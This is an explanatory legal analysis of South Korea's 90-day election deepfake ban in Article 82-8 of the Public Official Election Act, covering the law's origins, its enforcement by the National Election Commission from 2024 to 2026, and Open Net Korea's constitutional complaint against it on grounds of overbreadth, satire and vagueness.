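# Open Net Korea and the election deepfake ban in Korea's Public Official Election Act

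## What the ban prohibits and how it became law

Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act makes it a crime to campaign with deepfakes during the 90 days before an election. The Act defines deepfakes as virtual sounds, images or videos that are made with artificial intelligence (AI) or similar technology and are hard to distinguish from reality. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, added the article in December 2023, and it has applied since 29 January 2024. The ban covers deepfakes whether or not their content is true and whether or not they are labeled, and this breadth is the source of the constitutional dispute about it.

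Open Net Korea (Open Net) is a South Korean group that campaigns and litigates for freedom of expression online. On 1 October 2025, it asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban, and it announced the complaint in a press release, *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025).

The National Election Commission (the election commission) is the constitutional body that runs South Korean elections and enforces campaign rules. Article 12 of the Act, as published in the Ministry of Government Legislation's official text, *공직선거법* (2024), puts it in overall charge of elections and lets it cancel or change unlawful decisions by the local commissions below it. The election commission also writes the detailed rules on labels, publishes guidance on how it interprets the law, asks websites to delete illegal posts and reports suspects to investigators.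 Its guidance is good evidence of how it will enforce the ban but weaker evidence of how a judge would rule, because courts decide guilt.

### From campaign avatars to a statute

Deepfakes entered Korean politics in the run-up to the presidential election of March 2022. Yoon Seok-yeol, the People Power Party candidate, released "AI Yoon Seok-yeol", a synthetic double with his face and voice that answered questions. "Chatbot Lee Jae-myung" and "AI Kim Dong-yeon" also drew attention. The election commission applied the existing law to these avatars. According to the legal reporter Kim Myeong-hun, the guidelines it announced in January 2022 allowed a campaign to use a deepfake video if the campaign labeled it as one and kept it free of falsehood and defamation. The commission also warned, according to Koo's *'AI Election Campaigning, Restriction' Issue*, that a third party who made such a video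 without the consent of the candidate or party could face punishment.

Many in the Democratic Party thought this was not enough. In December 2021, 44 of its lawmakers, including Jeong Pil-mo, had said at a press conference that false and manipulated information undermines the foundation of a fair election when voters have to judge candidates by it. Another lawmaker, Lee Hae-sik, proposed a bill against audio, images and video that made a candidate appear to have said or done something they had not, with penalties of up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 6 million won. The Democratic lawmaker Kang Deuk-gu raised the concern about voters' judgment with the commission. According to Koo, it replied that the Assembly should decide whether to restrict AI campaigning, considering the effect on the free formation of opinion and on the fairness of elections.

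The Assembly took up the issue in earnest only before the general election of April 2024. Nam In-soon, the Democratic lawmaker who chaired its Special Committee on Political Reform, argued that false information in realistic synthetic images and video can distort voters' judgment. Jo Won-yong, a professor at the commission's training institute, thought a persuasive fake could sway people who had no settled view of a politician. Asia Economy's *Election Year, Deepfake Targeting Swing Voters*, which quotes both, also describes a fabricated recording in which a liberal candidate seemed to discuss raising beer prices and rigging the election. It spread in Slovakia days before a vote. The article reports no major domestic case after AI Yoon Seok-yeol, so the Assembly was acting on foreign examples and a forecast, which are reasonable grounds for legislation. Nearly all of these arguments are about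 deception, but a deepfake does not have to deceive anyone to violate the resulting law.

On 24 November 2023 the committee's bill subcommittee split over whether to block AI campaigning at all and how to punish false content, and there was talk of dropping the bill. On 4 December it unanimously approved a compromise. Kim Young-bae, who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters that campaigns could use labelled deepfakes in normal times but none in the last 90 days before an election, according to Asia Economy's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*.

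The 90-day period seems to come from deadlines already in the Act. Kim tied it to the date when lawmakers must stop holding meetings to report on their parliamentary work. Candidates' book launches and appearances in advertisements must stop on the same day. Kim also cited California's 60-day period and Texas's 30-day period as models, but neither explains the choice of 90 days.

The full committee approved the bill on 5 December. Asia Economy's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* presented the session as the end of avatars like Yoon's. The plenary vote followed on 20 December, less than four weeks after the deadlock. Lawmakers had expected the ban to start on 11 January 2024, 90 days before the election of 10 April. But a supplementary provision delayed it until a month after promulgation, so the ban covered only the last 72 days before its first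 election.

### Article 82-8(1), element by element

Paragraph 1 prohibits anyone from producing, editing, distributing, screening or posting a deepfake for an election campaign from 90 days before election day until election day. The National Election Commission's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), its casebook for the local elections of 3 June 2026, contains the most detailed reading of that paragraph.

The ban applies to ordinary voters and even to the candidate whose face appears in the clip, as Kim Young-bae confirmed about candidates when the subcommittee agreed the text. In April 2025 the commission warned that it is an offence to make a deepfake image or cloned voice of a favoured contender and post it on social media with words of support, Kim Myeong-hun reported. The commission had in mind people who had just discovered AI image tools through the trend for profile pictures in the style of the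 animation studio Ghibli.

The ban period also affects deepfakes posted before it begins, because the commission tells campaigns to delete their existing online deepfakes before the 90th day. Under Articles 90 and 93 of the Act, which restrict banners and printed matter, the restricted period for by-elections begins only once the need for the election is certain. Article 82-8 has no such clause, so, read literally, it can cover days when no election was expected.

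The ban also applies only if the person making or sharing the deepfake does so for an election campaign. Article 58 defines a campaign as conduct aimed at winning an election for someone or preventing someone's election, and it exempts simple expressions of opinion and ordinary party activity. The Supreme Court judges this aim objectively, by whether a voter looking at the outward act in its circumstances would recognise an aim to elect or defeat a particular candidate. The commission's casebook quotes this test from a 2016 judgment. Some deepfakes remain lawful in the last 90 days before an election because they are not made or shared with that aim. A party may use them in routine activity, and anyone may use them to urge people to vote, provided the message does not favour or oppose a party or candidate. Legislators may use them in reports on their own work, which gives incumbents an option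 that challengers lack, but the commission treats such a report as campaigning if a supporter publishes it for the legislator.

The statute's wording, AI "and the like", could cover almost any software, but the commission reads it more narrowly. A picture retouched by hand in a program such as Photoshop or Paint normally falls outside the ban, while the output of an AI function in the same program can fall within it. Two equally convincing fakes may therefore have different legal status depending on the tool used to make them. The ban also excludes text, even when a chatbot wrote it and the user posts it as a screenshot, because the article covers only sound, images, video and similar material.

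Most of the uncertainty about what the ban covers comes from the phrase "difficult to distinguish from reality." Under the commission's reading, a clip can meet this test even if a careful viewer, or one who knows about deepfakes, could spot the fake, and the commission disregards any label. For a drawing or cartoon character that speaks with a candidate's voice, it considers the whole clip, including the setting and what the character says, and applies the ban if viewers might take the situation for a real one. This holds even if the voice is a genuine recording. At a meeting with internet portals in April 2025, the commission went further and treated even the slightest possibility of misunderstanding as a violation, according to Asia Economy's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. That is hard to reconcile with the statute, because a clip can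 mislead a few inattentive viewers without being difficult for most people to tell from reality.

Any one of the five acts is enough to violate the ban. Someone who makes a clip for a campaign but never shows it has still produced it, and someone who only passes on another person's clip has distributed it. Article 255(5) sets the penalty at up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly 6,800 to 34,000 euros). Prosecutors need not prove that the clip was false, misled anybody or was likely to affect the vote. In Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024), Lasse Schuldt sees this as the break with earlier Asian laws on false news, most of which required at least probable harm.

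### The labelling rule and the false-statement offence

Outside the 90-day ban period, Article 82-8(2) requires anyone who makes or shares a deepfake for a campaign to mark it, in the form the commission prescribes, so that people can clearly recognise it as virtual material made with AI. A breach brings an administrative fine of up to 10 million won under Article 261(3), which is the same amount as the minimum fine a court can impose for violating the ban.

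False content falls under a much older crime, publishing false facts about a candidate (Article 250). Paragraph 1 applies, as the Supreme Court restated in *2025도4697* (2025), when a person who wants a candidate elected publishes, by speech, broadcast or other means, something untrue about that candidate's conduct or similar matters. The maximum penalty is five years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. Paragraph 2 covers falsehoods meant to defeat a candidate and carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 5 million to 30 million won. The 2023 amendment added paragraph 4, which imposes a heavier penalty when the falsehood comes in a deepfake without the required label. The duty to label exists only outside the 90 days, so the heavier penalty also applies only then.

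Oddly, an honest, labelled deepfake in the final 90 days before an election carries a longer maximum sentence than an ordinary lie in a candidate's favour.

### One clip, 100 days and 80 days before the vote

Suppose a candidate's team uses AI to make a realistic video of her reading out pledges she has made. The team adds the prescribed label and posts the video on her social media page. The Act allows anyone who may campaign to do so on social media all year. The table shows how the Act applies to this video and to three others, each differing from it in one respect.

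| Clip | 100 days before the vote | 80 days before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic, labelled, true | Lawful | Crime under the 90-day ban |
| No label | Administrative fine of up to 10 million won | Crime under the 90-day ban |
| False content | False-statement offence | Crime under the 90-day ban, and possibly the false-statement offence too |
| Obvious cartoon | Lawful, with no duty to label | Lawful |

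In the first row, only the date has changed. The candidate agreed to the video, the pledges are hers and every viewer can read the label, but the team faces up to seven years in prison for posting it 80 days before the election. Posting it 100 days before the election does not protect the team if the video stays up, because the commission expects the team to remove it before the 90-day mark.

Removing the label matters on day 100 but doesn't affect whether the team breaks the ban on day 80. If the content is false, a label gives little protection on either date. For example, if the AI candidate claims a university degree that the real candidate doesn't have, the team can be guilty of the false-statement offence however clearly it labels the clip. On day 100, leaving out the label as well would trigger the heavier penalty in paragraph 4.

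Neither paragraph of Article 82-8 applies to the cartoon, which is not a deepfake because nobody would mistake it for a recording. The article would apply if the team gave the cartoon her voice and a believable setting. Official statements might also mislead campaigners. At a government briefing on 14 April 2026, seven weeks before the local elections, Interior Minister Yoon Ho-jung described election campaigns using AI as illegal whether or not they carry a label, according to Asia Economy's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026). Taken literally, that would prohibit the cartoon too, although Article 82-8 does not.

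## Enforcement in the April 2024 election and after

The election commission first enforced the ban in the campaign for the legislative election of 10 April 2024. The Korea Herald's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024) reports that by 16 February, less than three weeks after the ban took effect, the commission had found 129 deepfakes it judged unlawful, and that three days later it announced a task force against deceptive AI content. Infosecurity Magazine (2024) reports that about 70 employees searched for deepfakes. Most of those they found were on social media and altered real video of an opposing candidate, distorting parts of a speech or changing all of it.

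The Korea Times' *April 10 elections under threat from AI deepfake manipulation* describes a YouTube clip from around that time in which Han Dong-hoon, then interim leader of the People Power Party, seemed to compare liberals to gangsters at a press conference. The article also reports that Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs a Seoul non-profit on AI ethics, was most worried that someone would post a defamatory deepfake the day before the vote and millions of people would watch it, leaving journalists and officials no time to check it. Enforcement would have to be very fast to help in that case.

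The commission found 387 deepfake posts from 29 January to 9 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reported that the Interior Ministry later put the total at 388. The first count leaves out election day, which may explain the difference. The rate of discovery fell from nearly seven posts a day up to 16 February to about five a day afterwards. Some of the early finds were probably old posts that became unlawful when the ban began, but people may also have grown more careful, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

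Deepfakes were a tiny part of the commission's work online. By the eve of the election, it had asked for about 73,000 posts to be deleted for violations of all kinds, according to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*. That is roughly 190 requests for every deepfake it found.

None of the 388 posts appears to have led to a prosecution under the ban. Choi (2025), in *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election*, reported that a year after the election police had yet to secure an indictment under the new provision, though they said defamation law was also available. Prosecutors normally have six months from election day to bring election charges. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the deadline was 3 December, according to Kwon (2026) in *울산 지방선거 사범 130명…4년 새 2.4배 급증*. For the April 2024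 election it fell in October of that year, so by the time of Choi's report it was too late to bring charges for nearly all offences from that campaign.

The commission had not asked for charges over deepfakes either, and it filed its first criminal complaint about one only in May 2025. During the 2024 campaign, it made more than 180 complaints and requests for investigation over other matters. It seems to have focused on removing deepfakes and rarely, if ever, sought to have anyone punished for them.

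Lee concluded in *AI and Elections* that South Korea had limited the impact of deepfakes in this election. The low count fits that view but is weak evidence for it, because staff could count only the posts they found, and the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people believed them. The limits of the technology may also have mattered more than the law. In February 2024 Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, told The Korea Times that anyone could make a deepfake image on a phone in about ten minutes but that video was still "a bit complicated". By April 2025, according to Choi, free public tools could produce a realistic campaign-style deepfake in under two minutes.

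### How the commission handles a suspected deepfake

The fullest accounts of the procedure date from 2025 and 2026, when the commission had more staff and better software than in April 2024. The first step is a manual search. AFP's *AI disinfo tests South Korean laws ahead of local elections* describes 19 monitors at the commission's headquarters in Gwacheon searching Instagram, YouTube, chatrooms and the online fan clubs of local politicians. A data analyst maps who distributed earlier fakes, where and when, to help the monitors find new ones faster. They see much less of what people share privately, and a commission official said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) that group chats on the messaging app KakaoTalk are hard to monitor.

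Next, staff have to establish that AI made the clip. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025) sets out three stages:

1. A monitor watches and listens to the clip.
2. If that does not settle the matter, staff run it through detection software and cross-check the result with other models.
3. AI experts make the final judgment.

The main program is Aegis, which the National Forensic Service built with the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. They designed it to recognise pictures made by diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Conventional detectors often miss these pictures.

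Detection software has improved since 2024 but still makes mistakes. The police announced their own tool in March 2024, trained on 5.2 million pieces of data from about 5,400 Koreans and related figures. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it needed five to ten minutes per clip and had an 80 percent chance of telling whether a video was authentic, and that the police planned to use its results to direct investigations, not as direct evidence. Officials told AFP that the commission's programs were about 92 percent accurate in 2026.

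If staff checked 1,000 suspicious clips, half of them real, with software that is right 92 percent of the time, the software would miss about 40 fakes and wrongly flag about 40 real recordings. Without human review, the commission could ask platforms to delete real footage of a candidate.

Even a perfect detector would help establish only one element of the offence. Someone would still have to decide whether the clip is hard to distinguish from reality and whether the person who made or shared it was campaigning. An official at the forensic service said in 2025 that developers were also equipping Aegis to assess malicious intent, which is not an element of the offence.

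Once the commission confirms a violation, it asks the poster or the platform to take the clip down under Articles 82-4 and 82-8 of the Act, without waiting for a court ruling. It cannot delete posts itself, and platforms differ in how quickly they act. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* published figures that the commission gave to Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party lawmaker, on 251,379 unlawful posts from four elections between 2022 and 2025. Domestic platforms took 3.5 days on average to delete a post, foreign platforms took 13.6 days, and 11,105 posts were still online. These averages cover every offence, so deepfakes may come down faster. At similar speeds, though, deletion would come too late for the eve-of-election video that Jeon described.

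Most cases end with the deletion request. If staff suspect that someone acted deliberately, the commission can open an internal inquiry and then issue a warning, ask investigators to look into the case or file a criminal complaint. Investigators and prosecutors handle the case after a referral or complaint.

### More monitors and many more posts

For the presidential election of 3 June 2025, the commission set up a special response team on 9 April. This team and those of the 17 cities and provinces had about 500 people looking for deepfakes. They found 10,510 items, according to Interior Ministry figures that Ahn reports. That is 27 times the total for 2024.

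Extra staff probably explain only part of this increase. If the figures of 70 and 500 employees are comparable, the number of finds per employee still rose almost fourfold. AI tools had also become easier to use, the commission had new software, and a presidential race focuses national attention on a few candidates. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much each factor contributed.

The government broadened its crackdown for the local elections of 3 June 2026. The commission had a 440-member team working from December 2025. On 26 February the heads of the prosecution service and the police promised to track down people who make and spread deepfakes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. By mid-April the prosecution was mobilising 600 investigators against AI-generated falsehoods and smears, according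 to OECD's *South Korean Prosecution Mobilizes Against AI-Generated Election Misinformation* (2026). Prime Minister Kim Min-seok held the customary ministerial meeting on fair elections on 14 April, more than a month earlier than usual, and the government's press release gave AI-driven fake news as the reason. The government also said it would seek the maximum penalties, according to OECD's *South Korean Government Cracks Down on AI-Generated Deepfake Election Content*.

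Korea JoongAng Daily reports that by 20 May the commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 deepfake posts connected with the local elections. In the same campaign it had filed two criminal complaints, made one request for investigation and issued 32 warnings, or about one formal step against a person for every 250 posts. A week later, deletion requests had reached 10,319, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, an increase of more than 200 a day.

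The police figures for the same election are larger but don't count deepfakes separately. By 27 May, officers had caught 921 people for "black propaganda", a category that covers smears and false news of every kind. Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* reports that police had caught 4,191 suspected election offenders by election day, with black propaganda the largest group.

The deletion counts are good evidence of how much realistic AI material the commission found and considered unlawful, but poor evidence of harm, because the ban requires no proof of harm. A harmless clip counts as much as a fabricated confession. AFP mentions that monitors recently found a slick AI-made K-pop song that praised one politician and mocked rivals. Commission staff told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why they interfere with posts made simply out of fan support. Estimating harm would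 require knowing at least how many of the posts were false and how many people saw them before they came down.

The counts also do not show whether the ban deters people. Nobody knows how many deepfakes would have appeared without it, so the 27-fold increase does not prove that it failed. The count also rises when monitoring increases and falls when deepfakes move to private chats, even if the number in circulation stays the same. The ban may well deter candidates, who risk their reputations and careers, much more than anonymous supporters. In May 2026, for example, thousands of people viewed an AI-generated picture of a man resembling Cho Kuk, a candidate in a parliamentary by-election, carrying shopping bags through a market. Cho's campaign said it had not made the picture. If campaigns have stopped making deepfakes while their supporters make more, the total would not show the change.

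### Three "first" cases under three provisions

Commission statements and press reports describe several events as the first enforcement of the deepfake rules. Each event concerns a different provision, so the accounts conflict less than they seem to.

| Provision | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day ban | Three YouTube channel operators | The commission filed its first criminal complaint under the ban on 29 May 2025 |
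| Labelling rule | Two people in North Gyeongsang Province | A local election commission imposed the first reported fines, 5 million won each, in December 2025 |
| False-statement offence, with the heavier penalty for deepfakes | A would-be candidate in Ulsan | The commission filed the first complaint on 9 February 2026, and a court imposed a fine of 2 million won, announced on 3 December 2026 |

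The commission filed the May 2025 complaint five days before the presidential vote. According to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, it accused the three operators mainly of posting images of candidates in prison uniforms 35 times on online community boards and publishing ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders presented news-style reports for or against particular candidates. The commission evidently thinks that a synthetic presenter can make a video unlawful under the ban, even when the presenter is not a copy of any candidate.

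The commission's branch in a small city imposed the North Gyeongsang fines without going through a criminal court, because two people had not disclosed, as the Act requires, that their material for the 2026 local elections was a deepfake. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) calls this the first enforcement case since the rules were enacted. That is correct if enforcement means a penalty, since the complaint against the YouTube operators seven months earlier was only an accusation.

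In Ulsan, a man seeking the Democratic Party's nomination for mayor of Nam District posted a fake news report on social media. In it, an AI-generated anchor announced that Time magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. The commission filed its complaint on 9 February, and he withdrew two weeks later. Korea JoongAng Daily calls this the first report to the police since the deepfake provisions were added, but that overlooks the three YouTube operators. The daily Segye Ilbo more precisely calls it the first complaint under the heavier penalty for false deepfakes.

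The Ulsan District Court's fine of 2 million won is far below the maximum penalties the government had promised. It is also less than half of what each of the two people in North Gyeongsang had to pay for a missing disclosure. The man could also lose the right to vote and to stand for office for five years. Under Articles 18 and 19 of the Act, this happens to anyone fined 1 million won or more for an election offence once the judgment is final.

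The 90-day period for the 2026 local elections began on 5 March, so both the Ulsan video and the North Gyeongsang material fell outside it. The authorities could have imposed both penalties even if the Assembly had passed only the labelling rule and the heavier penalty for false deepfakes, without the ban.

### The South Gyeongsang campaign

The largest investigation linked to deepfakes in the 2026 elections concerned the campaign of Park Wan-su, the People Power Party governor of South Gyeongsang Province. According to Joo (2026), in *'박완수 캠프 딥페이크 의혹' 4명 영장 기각*, investigators suspected current and former provincial officials of ordering deepfake videos that smeared Park's Democratic rival, Kim Kyoung-soo, and of supplying internal provincial documents. When the police applied for arrest warrants against four people in August, the broadcaster KNN described the suspected offence as recruiting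 a video maker and providing lodging and pay. The Changwon District Court refused all four warrants on 28 August because investigators already had much of the evidence and the suspects needed to be able to defend themselves.

In November the police rejected the deepfake allegation, concluding that the videos were not realistic enough to be hard to distinguish from reality (Lee Min-jae, 2026, *'선거법 위반' 박완수 지사 불송치...캠프 12명 송치*). They sent 12 people's cases to prosecutors on other grounds and dropped the case against the governor for lack of evidence.

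On 2 December prosecutors indicted ten of the 12. According to Jeong (2026), in *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져*, nine are charged with giving or taking money to produce promotional videos, and three, some of them among the nine, are charged with involvement in the election as public officials. None of the ten is charged over deepfakes, and paying for the videos would be the same offence if the campaign had hired a film crew.

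The police seem to have required more realism than the commission, which had told internet portals that any possibility of misunderstanding was enough. If both keep to these readings, the commission can have a video deleted as an illegal deepfake even if the police would not consider it a deepfake.

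## Open Net's objections on political speech, satire and vagueness

Open Net objects to the wording of the 90-day ban more than to its enforcement. In its press release, Open Net points out that the ban applies regardless of whether a clip is true or false, states a fact or an opinion, carries a label, or was made with the consent of the person shown. Open Net does not deny that the state may act against false material that misleads voters, but it objects that the ban also covers all other campaign deepfakes, even though political speech should receive more protection than most speech. It does not argue against the labelling rule.

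This accurately describes what the ban ignores, but Open Net overstates its case by also calling the ban unconditional. The ban applies only to clips that are realistic and used for campaigning, so it covers Open Net's own examples only if they meet both conditions.

### The examples in the complaint

The clearest example is a candidate promoting her pledges. The ban plainly covers a realistic AI video of her reading them out, but she could usually film the same speech with a camera, so the main effect is to make her spend more time and money. Voters lose more information when a camera is no substitute, such as when she wants to show a railway station she promises to build. An AI picture of the station could violate the ban if viewers might think the station exists. Under the election commission's interpretation, the same picture drawn by hand in ordinary design software normally would not.

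Open Net also gives the example of someone reconstructing an event whose footage is missing or destroyed, but which other evidence has shown to be true "to some degree". If a voter makes a realistic AI video of a candidate taking a bribe and posts it to stop his election, the ban applies even if a court has already convicted the candidate of taking that bribe. The commission gave a similar example in April 2025 when, according to Kim Myeong-hun, it warned voters against making a deepfake to draw attention to an issue about a candidate they oppose and posting it with a call for that candidate's defeat. A broadcaster that reconstructs such an event in a news report has a better defence, because ordinary reporting is not campaigning.

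The ban clearly covers campaign reconstructions, but they are a weak example of harmless speech. The maker has to invent the candidate's expression, gestures and tone of voice, and viewers may later remember the result as real footage. People will also disagree about whether an event proven only "to some degree" happened.

It is less clear whether the ban covers cosmetic edits. Suppose a campaign uses an AI tool to replace a grey sky with a blue one in a real photograph of a rally. The campaign could argue that the result is still a photograph of a real event, not a virtual image. But the statute forbids editing as well as producing deepfakes, and it sets no minimum for how significant an edit must be. A prosecutor could therefore bring a case over the sky, though none of the known enforcement cases concerned anything so trivial. Other background edits, such as filling empty seats at the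 rally, are more than cosmetic because they would mislead voters about the candidate's support.

The last example concerns people who campaign through a virtual persona to hide their identity, either voters who fear reprisals or members of minorities who fear social pressure. The ban probably covers a realistic persona even if it resembles no living person, as the commission's complaint over AI-generated newsreaders suggests. These people can still write anonymously or use an obvious cartoon.

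People also use realistic personas to deceive. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Social Media Accounts Spread Political Misinformation in South Korea* (2026) describes accounts on which men posed as young women, using AI-generated images, to spread political messages. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon, I Love You* reports that a conservative YouTube channel inserted an image of a young woman with the national flag into a real rally for Yoon. Viewers cannot tell whether a persona protects a real supporter's identity or depicts a supporter who doesn't exist. A label would remove most of the deception while leaving the speaker anonymous, but the ban applies whether or not the content is labelled.

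### Satire and the Yoon video

The Act has no exception for satire, so a satirical clip falls outside the ban only if it is unrealistic or is not campaigning. Obvious cartoons fall outside it, but photorealistic satire is harder to classify because "difficult to distinguish from reality" can describe how a picture looks or whether the event in it could have happened. For example, a picture of a candidate on a throne of banknotes may look like a photograph although nobody would believe the scene. The ban covers that picture if the phrase refers to how it looks, but not if it refers to whether the event could have happened.

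The commission's guidance on cartoons that speak with a candidate's voice favours the second meaning, because the test is whether viewers might think the situation is real. The casebook has no equivalent rule for photorealistic pictures. A lot of satire works because it is briefly believable, and the ban covers such satire under either meaning.

The commission's May 2025 criminal complaint included pictures of candidates in prison uniforms. Someone might post such a picture to comment on what a candidate deserves, much as a newspaper cartoonist would draw one. The commission seems to have given that possibility little weight when it included the pictures.

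Korea's best-known dispute about satire and deepfakes began with a 46-second video in which President Yoon Seok-yeol seems to confess that he has ruined the country. The Nation's *Fake compilation video featuring President Yoon goes viral* reports that the video came from a television speech Yoon gave in February 2022, during the presidential campaign, though early accounts called the video a deepfake. Its maker had cut up the speech and rearranged the pieces. The video's title presented it as a virtual, or fictional, confession. The first version appeared on TikTok on 23 November 2023, according to Lead Stories' *South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol Did NOT Make 'Confession Of Conscience'* (2024).

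On 21 February 2024, three months later and during the campaign for the April election, the Seoul police asked the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which reviews online content, to have the video deleted and blocked, Asia Business Daily reported. A subcommittee agreed unanimously on 23 February. According to Asia Business Daily's *War Against Deepfakes... US Biden and Trump Also*, the regulator considered the video the first domestic deepfake that could cause social unrest, although the maker had only edited real footage.

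Open Net and several other groups protested outside the Seoul police headquarters on 27 February. According to their statement, published by Open Net (2024), the police had accepted a defamation complaint from the People Power Party and were also applying Article 82-8, then less than a month old. Son Ji-won, a lawyer at Open Net, argued that the video was not defamatory because it was explicitly presented as fiction and expressed opinions without asserting any facts about Yoon. Son suspected that the police had used the deepfake provision because the defamation case was weak. Another speaker, Oh Byoung-il of the digital rights group Jinbonet, defended the video but accepted that the country needed a serious discussion of which election deepfakes to regulate and which to protect.

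The Yoon video is a poor example of what the ban covers. It was edited without AI, and the commission's guidance excludes such editing. Yoon was also not a candidate in the legislative election, so voters might not have seen the video as campaigning. An AI version of the same confession would have met the requirement that AI be used, but voters might still not have seen it as campaigning. A realistic AI clip of a parliamentary candidate confessing would probably have met both conditions.

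In the end the police relied on defamation law. Asia Business Daily's *What's Wrong with Satirical Videos of the President* reports that by May 2024 the police were investigating the maker, a man in his fifties, and nine people who had posted the video. Son attended the questioning of one of the nine, who had downloaded and reposted the clip. According to Son, this person was so afraid of being treated like a political prisoner that they changed their social media account and put their shop up for sale.

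The case is therefore poor evidence of what the ban forbids, but better evidence that police may invoke it before anyone has established how a clip was made, and that an investigation can frighten people whether or not it leads to a conviction. A win for Open Net would also change little for satirists of this kind, because the regulator blocked the video and the police pursued its maker under other laws. In February 2025, the regulator blocked two more videos mocking Yoon. One was an animation of Yoon and his wife in jail, which Open Net's *[Joint Statement] Condemns the KCSC for which censors satire contents* (2025) describes as neither a deepfake nor misleading.

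### Whether AI is only a means of expression

Open Net's broadest argument is that technology is a tool of expression. People have always used new tools to express themselves more vividly, and Open Net thinks that criminalizing the choice of tool denies this history and violates the essence of free expression. Free-speech groups elsewhere argue similarly. Coleman (2025), in *FIRE Testimony in Opposition to S 23*, told Vermont legislators that AI is a new opportunity for communication, like the printing press, the camera and the internet, and that constitutional protection does not start over with each invention.

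The argument works well against the commission's distinction between AI and manual editing, since voters have no reason to care which software produced a convincing fake. It is weaker against the ban as a whole, because the ban does not cover AI text or AI cartoons. The government can argue that it is regulating realistic fabrication, and that the law specifies AI because AI has made such fabrication easy.

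The government could add that realistic fakes persuade differently from other claims. Someone who reads that a candidate took a bribe knows it is an accusation, but someone who watches a fake video of the candidate taking the money may think it is proof. Fakes also spread fast, and on the eve of a vote a candidate has no time to answer one. Kim Myeong-hun reported that the commission gave a version of this reason in April 2025, when it warned that falsehood and slander can do candidates damage that is hard to repair and can distort the election result.

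Labels are only a partial remedy because people can remove them. As the Yoon video spread, people often dropped the part of the title that identified it as fiction, and lawmakers and journalists began to speculate that it was a deepfake, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea's Yoon accused of using 'fake news' crackdown to gag dissent*. The president's office also rejected the argument that labelling the video as virtual in its title made it acceptable.

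These are good reasons to act quickly against deceptive clips, and even to distrust labels. They are much weaker reasons to ban the candidate's own pledge video. If the video loses its label, voters may wrongly believe she was filmed, but they will still know what she promises. Time is also short mainly in the last days of a campaign. A candidate who finds a fake 80 days before the vote has weeks to expose it.

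A more practical defence of the ban is that officials can enforce it without deciding what is true. In December 2023, Open Net itself opposed a bill that would have let regulators order the removal of "false and manipulated information" online, arguing that it comes close to censorship when an agency rules on truth before a court does (Open Net, 2023). A test based on falsehood would require the commission to make such rulings during a campaign, when it has little time to investigate. Open Net could reply that courts should judge falsehood, but courts would usually rule after the election.

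This is probably the best defence of a rule that applies whether or not a deepfake's content is true. It does not explain why the rule also applies when the candidate has consented, which officials can usually check by asking. An exception for candidates who approve deepfakes of themselves would protect most pledge videos without requiring the commission to judge whether their content is true. It would not protect satire, since few candidates would consent to it.

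### Vagueness as a separate objection

A law can be too broad without being vague. The ban clearly covers a realistic, labelled and truthful pledge video, so the objection to punishing a candidate for posting one is that the ban is too broad. A law is vague when people cannot tell in advance whether it covers what they want to do. Korea's rule of clarity requires criminal laws to be worded clearly enough for people to know what they prohibit.

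The English press release on the complaint relies on the rule against excessive restriction, the Constitutional Court's proportionality test, and makes no vagueness claim. The petition itself may include one, and Open Net is familiar with the argument. In *선거보도 심의제도의 문제점과 합헌적 개선 방안* (2022), Son Ji-won objected to rules that let officials sanction "unfair" election reporting, because fairness is too abstract and subjective a standard. Son cited a 2002 Constitutional Court decision finding that unclear limits on speech also restrict expression the constitution protects.

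In a statement in December 2023, two days before the Assembly passed the deepfake ban, Open Net also attacked vague wording in two other bills, on online information. It objected to the words "distortion", "misleading" and "manipulation", and warned that officials might act against parody because some readers could mistake it for fact. The same worry applies to the ban, but Open Net's February 2024 statement on the Yoon video did not call Article 82-8 vague. Open Net may have left the argument out because a court can cure vagueness by reading a law narrowly, and Open Net wants the ban struck down.

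The argument would have some force against the phrase "difficult to distinguish from reality", which does not specify who must find it difficult. According to the Korean press release of the industry's self-regulatory body, the commission gave two answers at its April 2025 meeting with internet companies. It treated any possibility of misunderstanding as a violation, but also explained that voters should be able to tell the difference intuitively, using ordinary common sense. The first answer would cover content that might mislead only the most gullible voters, even if an ordinary voter could tell it was fake.

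The casebook, published in March 2026, is more useful. Its standard seems to be an ordinary viewer taking a normal look, because it disregards what a careful viewer could spot. It also settles some small points. For example, decorative lettering is not realistic enough to count, and ordinary emoticons made without AI are outside the ban. But its test for cartoons with a candidate's voice does not specify how likely a mistake has to be.

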